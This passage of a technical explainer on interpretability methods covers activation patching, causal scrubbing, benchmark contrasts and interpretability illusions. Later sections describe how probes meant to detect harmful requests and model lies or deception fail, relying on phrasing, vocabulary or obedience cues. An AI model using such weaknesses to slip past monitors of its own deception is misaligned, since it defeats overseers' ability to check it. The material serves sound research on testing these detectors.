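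Logit differences have a weakness too. In the example above, a patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either city gives a difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend also checking each answer's score separately.

They also warn that the direction of the patch matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether it is necessary. The two can disagree when a behaviour depends on two components:

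| How the components combine | Denoising one of them | Noising one of them |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both | No recovery | Behaviour breaks |
| Either one is enough | Behaviour recovers | No change |

The case in the second row occurs in practice. When researchers ablate a head that copies the answer in the indirect-object circuit, backup heads partly take over, so the original head looks less important than it is.

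### Predicting the new output

A high recovery score shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. An interchange intervention tests a proposed explanation of what it computes. The researcher writes the explanation as a small procedure with named intermediate values, patches the component said to hold one of those values, and uses the procedure to predict the resulting output.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition. The explanation being tested is that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. For 17 + 25 it should carry, and for 30 + 47 it should not. If the researcher patches the carry value from the second problem into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Since 32 is not the answer to either problem, a component that held only the final answer would fail the test.

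Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted output. Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find which part of an activation holds a value. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it produces the predicted outputs. For the carry value, no method that Mueller and colleagues tried exceeded 66% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B or 46% in Gemma 2 2B, even in the best layer. They conclude that these models may not have a separate carry value, or may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

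The test also needs pairs on which the output should stay the same. In another of their tasks, a model answers questions about a city's country, continent and language, and the researchers try to change one of these properties without changing the others. Half of the questions are about the property they are changing and half are about another. Replacing a whole activation in Gemma 2 2B gave the right output only 46% to 49% of the time on average, because it tends to change all the properties together. DAS averaged 57% to 75%.

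### The same head under two contrasts

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher could corrupt the names in several ways. The table lists only the names, in order.

| Change | Names | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John, John | Mary | |
| Reverse the first two | John, Mary, John | Mary | Position of the answer |
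| Repeat the other name | Mary, John, Mary | John | Position and identity of the answer |
| Do both | John, Mary, Mary | John | Identity of the answer |
| Replace the first two | Alice, Bob, John | None | Both original names in the first clause, and the repetition |
| Replace all three | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | All the names, and the repetition |

Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head in GPT-2 small using two of these contrasts. The first repeated the other name, which kept both names in the sentence. The second replaced the first two names with random ones. They averaged each head's effect over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean for all heads. The table shows the results measured by logit difference. Head 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero.

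| Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Repeat the other name | Replace the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repetition | Detected | Not detected |
| 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer attention away from the repeated name | Detected | Not detected |
| 9.9 | Copies the remaining name | Detected | Detected |
| 9.6, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name | Not detected | Detected |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Work against the remaining name | Detected | Detected |

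Head 8.6 shows why the contrast matters. Heads of its type mainly signal which position to avoid. In the original sentence, the repeated name is in second position, so the signal makes later heads attend to the first name. If the researcher patches that signal into "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the later heads attend to Mary and the original answer returns. In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", the same signal makes them attend to Alice. The head works as before, but the patch can't restore the original answer because Mary is not in the sentence.

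The first contrast therefore supports the claim that head 8.6 carries information about which name to avoid. The second supports the claim that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 carry the identity of the name. Neither shows that an undetected head plays no part in the task. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 may have had some effect under the first contrast but fallen below the threshold, which depends on the size of the other heads' effects.

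Patching between a pair of prompts can't detect the role of anything the pair holds constant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss a component that detects that both are political leaders or makes the model answer with a country.

### Noise or a meaningful replacement

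Some researchers corrupt an input by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. This avoids writing a second prompt, but it gives the model embeddings that did not occur in training. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the key words for similar ones.

Zhang and Nanda first looked at how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 145 pairs of prompts. Earlier work with noise had suggested that the relevant computation was mostly in the early-middle MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers. With noise, they reproduced a clear peak around layer 16, but it almost vanished when they instead replaced the landmark or person in the prompt with another. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

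In the indirect-object task, noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repetition. Noise also disrupted the heads that copy the answer. On clean sentences, these heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a meaningful replacement, they did the same with the names' roles reversed, but after noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the signals from the heads that steer attention recovered the full logit difference after replacement (1.04), but only half of it after noise (0.49).

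The attention results are good evidence that noise can disturb the mechanism under study. The comparisons with known circuits are weaker evidence, because researchers found those circuits using meaningful replacements, which somewhat biases the comparison towards replacement. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, another language model, replacement gave results up to four times as concentrated as noise did.

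Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever suitable substitutes exist. They keep noise as an alternative for prompts with no comparable words and for pairs whose tokens can't be lined up.

### Exploring, confirming and causal scrubbing

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, used to find relevant components, from confirmatory patching, used to test a proposed circuit. For exploration, they recommend using pairs of inputs that differ narrowly and patching one component at a time. If only the position of the answer differs between the two inputs, any component with a large effect probably tracks that position.

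To confirm a hypothesis, they instead recommend using pairs that vary everything it mentions and replacing all the components outside the circuit at once. If the behaviour survives, the circuit probably contains what the model needs on those inputs. A narrow contrast would be too easy a test, because components that handle whatever stays constant could be missing from the circuit without affecting the result. The same reasoning is behind the freely mixed pairs that exposed failures in the indirect-object circuit.

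Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends confirmation by also replacing activations inside the circuit. A hypothesis about what a component computes implies that some inputs are equivalent for that component. The researcher randomly picks an input that should be equivalent to the original and patches in the component's activation from it. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist.

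Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". The hypothesis makes three sets of inputs interchangeable:

- The head reads only the first word, so its activation can come from "Nobel" followed by any word.
- The neuron's other input carries only the second word, so that can come from any word followed by "Peace".
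- Nothing else matters, so all other activations can come from random phrases.

If the model still answers "Prize", the hypothesis has passed a demanding test. If the answer changes, at least one supposedly irrelevant difference matters, and the researcher can restore the original activations one by one to find out which. In the indirect-object task, suppose the hypothesis is that certain heads carry only the position of the repeated name. The researcher could then replace those heads' activations with ones from sentences with different names, as long as the repeated name was in the same position.

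Causal scrubbing is better at finding omissions in a hypothesis than unnecessary detail. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent leaves nothing to replace, so it always passes. Passing is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many replacements.

### Fixed pairs and a private test set

Results depend on the contrast between the paired inputs, so two research groups can appear to disagree when they have tested different pairs. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) addresses this by fixing the counterfactual inputs for every example. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same fixed pairs.

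For the indirect-object task, MIB provides 10,000 sentences each for training, tuning and public testing. Each sentence has eight counterfactual versions, which cover most of the changes described above. Another 10,000 sentences form a private test set with names, objects, places and templates that appear nowhere else. Researchers upload their circuits or features to be tested on this set, but do not see its sentences.

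This prevents researchers from fitting a circuit to particular test sentences or switching to a more favourable contrast after seeing the results. The protection varies by task, since the private set for simple multiple-choice questions has only 50 examples.

A benchmark that fixes the contrast favours methods that use the same contrast. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so the best score is 0. They ran a fast approximation of activation patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Circuits scored 0.03 when the method chose components using counterfactual inputs, and 0.28 when it used average activations. They expected this because MIB also tests circuits with counterfactual inputs. The result shows which method best finds what MIB measures, but a different contrast might change the ranking.

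### How pairs can mislead

Activation patching copies activations from a position in one input to the same position in another, so the two inputs have to line up. If one landmark's name takes three tokens and the other's takes five, the researcher may copy an activation from the middle of a name into the word after it. Zhang and Nanda avoided this by giving both inputs in a pair the same number of tokens, and Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested. Models divide text into tokens differently, so *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of how models judge images and prompts, checks separately for each model which pairs are suitable. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) handles prompts of unequal length by lining up positions in the model's response instead.

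Matching the lengths of paired inputs excludes some inputs. A circuit tested only with single-token names may work differently on multi-token names, which are often less common.

Word frequency can mislead even when the lengths match. Suppose the clean prompt mentions a famous landmark and the corrupted prompt an obscure one. A component that only signals how familiar a landmark is could push the model towards "Paris", and so appear to encode the location. Running the pair in both directions would not reveal the mistake, because the signal for an obscure landmark could push the model away from "Paris". A better check is to choose landmarks whose names are about equally common and see whether the effect remains.

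Changing one word in a pair can also change two things at once. Repeating the other name changes both the position and the identity of the answer. To separate them, Mueller and colleagues used pairs that change position, identity or both. They found that, among the four heads that steer attention, position best matched heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, while identity best matched head 8.10. Similarly, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with pairs that swap either the symbol of the correct option or its content.

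Changing two things together can be useful if each hypothesis predicts a different output. In one of Mueller and colleagues' questions, the options are labelled A, B, C and D, and the correct colour is at D. The counterfactual question labels the options E, Z, F and L and puts the correct colour third, at F. If a component stores the position of the answer, patching it should make the model answer C. If it stores the letter, the model should answer F. If it stores neither, the answer should stay D. With DAS, the position predictions held on 96% of pairs in Gemma 2 2B's best layer, and the letter predictions held on 100%.

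Many researchers keep only the pairs that the model answers correctly, because if the model can't do the task, there may be no mechanism to find, and the denominator of the recovery score may be close to zero. But this filter also changes the input population. Mueller and colleagues discard an example if the model fails on the original or on any counterfactual used. On easy science questions, Gemma 2 2B was right 79% of the time on the originals, but only 55% of the time on versions with both reordered answers and random letters. At least 45% of the questions therefore drop out when the test includes those versions.

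Filtering may remove the examples that would refute the claim. For example, keeping only correct answers would remove nearly all the sentences about "the keys", described earlier, and the indirect-object circuit would then seem to work equally well for every object. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how many pairs they removed and testing the failures separately. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why models use words they have been told to avoid, patches 250 prompts, half of them failures and half successes where enough are available.

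### When a patch creates its own pathway

Even a well-chosen pair can mislead if the researcher patches only one direction in a component's activation. If *h* is the list of activations on the input being run and *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

*h* + (*p*′ − *p*)*v*

where *p* is the amount of *h* along *v*, and *p*′ is the same amount for the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

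They explain the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

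| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First and second units, equally mixed | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction works as well as patching the third unit. The inputs differ along this direction because of the disconnected unit, and patching in that difference switches on the dormant unit. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

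Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They trained directions with DAS to carry the answer's position, using pairs that differ only in the order of the first two names. One direction was in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed, where 100% means no lead remained on average.

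| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| After removing the disconnected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and replacing all of the layer's activations made the model slightly more likely to predict the correct name. Testing on held-out inputs didn't reveal the problem, even though the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

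Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main measurements but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that truly represents something may contain a disconnected part. They calculate that removing this part from the third unit in the tiny network leaves only 20% of the effect, so the removal test would wrongly reject that unit.

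That calculation assumes the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the remaining direction, which means restoring its length to 1. The output is then 5, so the full effect remains. But the mixed direction also passes this version of the test, because the tiny network has only one direction that affects its output. The example therefore shows neither that the test rejects good explanations nor that it catches bad ones.

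Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. They regard the MLP result as null because the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They also point out that a patch can halve a tiny lead without changing the model's behaviour. But the average lead in this task was about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect, even though the model usually still preferred the right name.

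The two groups also disagree about an experiment on recalling facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues found directions that often changed the answer to the intended one, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Measuring accuracy alone would not have exposed this problem. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer. They would train on many facts and test on others.

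Testing on other facts would catch a direction that works for only one pair, but the name-position experiment shows that a direction can generalise to new sentences and still work through a dormant pathway. Researchers who find a direction by training should therefore also patch the whole component. If patching the whole component has no effect, as in the MLP layer, the direction's success is weak evidence that the model normally uses it.

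## Testing on kinds of input not used to form the claim

Machine learning researchers usually set aside a random part of the dataset before starting. Testing on it can expose claims that fit only the examples the researcher studied, but not claims that depend on a quirk of the whole dataset, because the random part has the same quirk. For example, if every harmful request in a dataset is a question and every harmless one is a command, a classifier that detects question marks will get a perfect score on the part set aside.

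To expose such a mistake, researchers need a held-out distribution, a kind of input that played no part in forming the claim. Each choice of what to hold out tests a different generalisation.

| Held out | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the dataset | One in five questions from the same website | The claim covers more inputs from that source |
| A topic | Lies about history, after studying lies about geography | It does not depend on the subject |
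| A template | The same facts in a different sentence pattern | It does not depend on that wording |
| A language | The same sentences in French | It follows meaning rather than English words |
| A corpus | Novels, after studying encyclopedia articles | It survives a change of subject, style and length together |
| A task variant | Three people in the sentence instead of two | The same mechanism handles a wider version of the task |

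Inputs on a new topic may still share a template with the inputs used to form the claim. *Rift* (2026) used linear probes, which predict a property of the input from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Probes trained to detect a small language model's lies about geography, science or history also detected its lies about the other two subjects, with a perfect AUROC of 1. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template instead of deception.

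### One neuron on three corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) report the best-known failure of this kind in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied what individual neurons respond to in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's activations at a special position that BERT adds to the start of a text. Researchers often use these activations as a summary of the sentence.

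Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of the first three corpora tested, but the three meanings were unrelated.

| Corpus | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To see how common this was, the team had two annotators look at each of 87 sets of ten sentences and note any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared. Some sets contained a neuron's top-activating sentences, others contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mix of all the neurons), and the rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

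| Ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random sentences show that the annotators were not imagining patterns everywhere. But random directions, which nobody has reason to think meaningful, produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a consistent pattern in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent that concept. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging those with the same meaning.

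### Why the patterns changed

BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on the same subject form clusters. The sentence furthest along a direction tends to have others from its cluster close behind it, so a reader who looks at the top ten sentences sees a single subject. In another corpus, a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found support for both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier could use activations to distinguish the four corpora with high accuracy, so each corpus occupies its own region. They also measured how closely the distances among the top sentences matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for sets in which people found a pattern and 0.010 for sets in which they did not. Both values are low, but the difference is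 unlikely to be due to chance.

A few unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. In the Quora corpus, the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion remained when the team removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

Differences in activation level may explain part of the change. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, the ten sentences that most activated the neuron in one corpus all activated it more strongly than any sentence from the other. Some neurons may therefore respond to different things at different strengths, as described earlier for a single corpus.

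The team distinguished three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A global concept becomes more common as activation along a direction rises, wherever one starts. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along its direction would lead to more mathematical sentences in any corpus.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction has that meaning only in the region that one corpus occupies.
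- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept steadily becomes more common.

Top-activating sentences can look the same in all three cases. To distinguish global concepts from dataset-level ones, the researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation. For each of 915 tokens common to all four corpora, they then checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. If the order of the five groups were random, a steady rise or fall would occur 1.7% of the time.

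Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the pairings of a neuron and a token showed a trend in the token's frequency. Only 1.9% showed a trend in all four corpora, including 1.6% in which the trend had the same direction in each. If trends in different corpora were independent, the 1.6% would be about 0.06%. BERT therefore has some global directions. But a trend found in one corpus had only a 5% to 7% chance of holding in the same direction in all four, and those that did mostly involved common words such as "can", "is" and "are", rather than subjects like songs or battles.

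These numbers come from one model and one position in its last layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. SAE features may be less prone to it, but a researcher who has read a feature's top examples in only one corpus can't tell whether that feature is affected.

### Narrower claims and mixed corpora

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their work may avoid the illusion. They studied next-token neurons, whose output weights strongly favour one word, such as "go". Those weights are the same for every input, so the claim that the neuron promotes "go" doesn't depend on the choice of corpus, although claims about which contexts activate the neuron still do.

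Their other defence is that they took their texts from The Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Each of the 50 sets of top-activating texts they examined came from at least two parts of the collection, and most came from four or more. A pattern that people find across several sources is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

Neo and colleagues concede that this fails if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text. Suppose that questions about songs activate BERT's neuron 221 more strongly than anything in Wikipedia or the novels. If a researcher pooled the corpora and read the top ten sentences, all ten would be about songs, and the researcher would miss the other patterns. Ranking each part of a mixed corpus separately and comparing the results gives much better protection against this mistake.

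### Probes for harmful requests

Probes make the effect of a new dataset easy to measure because they produce a prediction for every input. Several research groups have proposed using them to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models.

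| Harmful training data | Random held-out part | New harmless prompts (Dolly) | New harmful prompts (HarmBench) | New harmful prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Each of the new test sets contains only harmless or only harmful prompts, so these percentages depend on where the probe draws the line between the two. A misplaced threshold could cause errors even in a probe that scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because in six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. For the largest Gemma model, it flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones.

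To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers then tested a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to activations. It usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar data, so high accuracy on that data does not require any understanding of harm.

GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should classify the new prompts as harmless, but the probes did so only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o also reworded these harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also classified safe questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful 40% to 80% of the time.

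These experiments are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary. They show less precisely which phrasing mattered, because GPT-4o's rewording may have changed several things at once, and some of the substituted prompts are odd English that neither training set would contain.

When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time on both familiar and new datasets. A probe can therefore fail on prompts that the model itself classifies well. The failure refutes the claim that this probe's direction represents harm, but the model may still be able to recognise harm. It also leaves open whether the model recognises harmful requests without being asked.

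### Probes for truth and lies

A probe can also pass a test on a new dataset for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes meant to detect truth, lies or deception. They had three language models answer questions under 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and again as a helpful assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as a helpful assistant. A probe that followed the persona's beliefs would be wrong only under this choice of definition.

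In this dataset, every false answer follows an instruction to adopt a persona, and every true one follows the instruction to be a helpful assistant. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting only the instruction, so the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the persona instruction. The table shows the AUROC of five of the earlier probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

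| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own instruction | Both under the persona instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
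| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe's mixed data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, although the questions and answers were the same. The first score came from new questions and personas, so it would have looked like strong evidence of generalisation. The score of the probe trained on replies to the same prompt hardly changed, which makes sense because the prompt could not have helped that probe during training.

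The test in the last column checks whether a probe detects obedience instead of truth. One example asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offers two answers: "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4. The eighth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. A second test sets truth against how likely the model was to produce an answer, and a third sets it against a belief that the persona holds privately. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests.

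The new probe's training data combined simple facts with questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, and each answer was labelled by its truth. The true answer was therefore not always the obedient one or the likely one. The probe's perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising, because its training data had the same design. Its 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because role-play did not appear in training. But truth conflicts with obedience and likelihood there too, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work with some other misleading cue. At least one such cue probably exists, because in Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona instruction.

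Other studies disagree about how far truth probes generalise, partly because they vary the inputs in different ways. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalise well across logical transformations, such as negation, and to question answering. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy drops markedly when it takes a few steps of computation to determine whether a statement is true. Both results can be correct, and a claim that a direction represents truth has to hold for both kinds of statement.

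Training probes on a wider range of data may help them transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single task did not transfer, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets did better. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transfer better between datasets when they use only a few directions that separate harmful from harmless personas, instead of the full activations.

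Separate probes for each type of deception may work better than a single probe for all types. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with one universal probe and by 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type. They made the matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but their experiments with synthetic data suggest that it is attainable if the type of deception is known in advance. As with next-token neurons, the narrower claim, here that a probe detects one type of deception, is more likely to hold.

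### Circuits on variants of a task

Researchers usually find a circuit from one set of prompts and name it after the task, as in "the indirect-object circuit". The name implies that the circuit would also explain the model's behaviour on other versions of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks:

- identifying the indirect object
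- entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box
- addition
- completing a repeated sequence

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks that changed the wording, the complexity or the kind of item but kept the rule the same. One indirect-object variant had three people instead of two, for example. They found a separate circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then compared variants in pairs. For variants *i* and *j*, the shortfall is

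shortfall = *f*(*C<sub>j</sub>*, *D<sub>j</sub>*) − *f*(*C<sub>i</sub>*, *D<sub>j</sub>*)

where *f* is faithfulness, *C<sub>i</sub>* is the circuit found on variant *i*, and *D<sub>j</sub>* is the test set for variant *j*. The formula thus compares the borrowed circuit with the one found on *j* itself. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts.

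| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs come from three models, GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and exclude tasks that a model performs badly. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task, and the results for each task are more informative. Sequence-completion circuits always transferred, while indirect-object circuits transferred both ways in only 3 of 21 pairs.

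Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The circuit that transfers may contain everything the other variant needs plus something extra, as a circuit that adds three numbers might also add two. Or the two mechanisms may be different but share some parts.

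The overlap between two circuits isn't enough to determine whether transfer occurs between them. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer, 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with two-way transfer.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

If a circuit found from narrow data fails on other variants, finding a new circuit from broader data can hide the problem instead of solving it. To show why, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal numbers, found a single circuit from the mixture, and tested it on each task. The table gives the faithfulness of Llama-3.1-8B circuits that keep 5% of the model's connections.

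| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was largely the addition and entity-binding circuits put together, although its faithfulness alone would suggest a general mechanism for both tasks. Neither task's own circuit can do the other task (first two rows). Of the mixed circuit's connections, just 28% appeared in both of those circuits, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

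The usual methods for finding circuits score each connection on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. A connection that matters a lot for half the prompts can get a high average even if it does nothing for the other half. High faithfulness on a varied dataset therefore shows that the circuit contains enough parts for all the inputs, but not that the model uses the same parts for each.

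The proposed solution, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), groups the prompts before averaging, according to which connections matter to each prompt. It then finds a circuit for each group. When the data contained different tasks, every group held prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, DCD also put the two variants mostly in separate groups.

The evidence is weaker for the circuits that DCD then finds. In four of those seven cases, different circuits clearly explained different variants, while random grouping revealed a boundary in two. For pairs with some transfer, DCD's circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups. The researchers also gave DCD the number of variants, because its automatic choice produced too many groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right because prompts can differ in which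 connections matter without differing in mechanism.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Transfer tests assume that the researcher chose a good circuit for the original inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) showed that choosing by faithfulness can lead to a poor circuit. They ran four automatic discovery methods on four tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, 30 times each with different prompts. They compared circuits of the same size on two measures. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's predicted probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Held-out behaviour was, for most tasks, how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on another 100 prompts.

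In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits, depending on the discovery method, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness behaved worse on held-out prompts. These prompts came from the same task, so the problem arises even when the kind of input stays the same.

Most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuit was worse by about one to two percentage points on average, and some of the mistakes may be due to chance. Others may arise because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still get more answers wrong. The mistakes were more frequent and sometimes much larger when the researchers ablated the rest of the model by setting its signals to zero. For one method, the preferred circuit was then worse by almost 12 points on average.

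Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the ablation. A circuit's components still receive signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals changes the conditions the components work in. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they picked 100 reversals that had persisted on fresh prompts and restored some of the original signals, leaving both circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher, again on fresh prompts. Trying up to 50 sets of signals per case made success easier, but in 60 cases it was enough to restore only about 5% of the candidate groups of signals.

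### Guarantees against changes to the dataset

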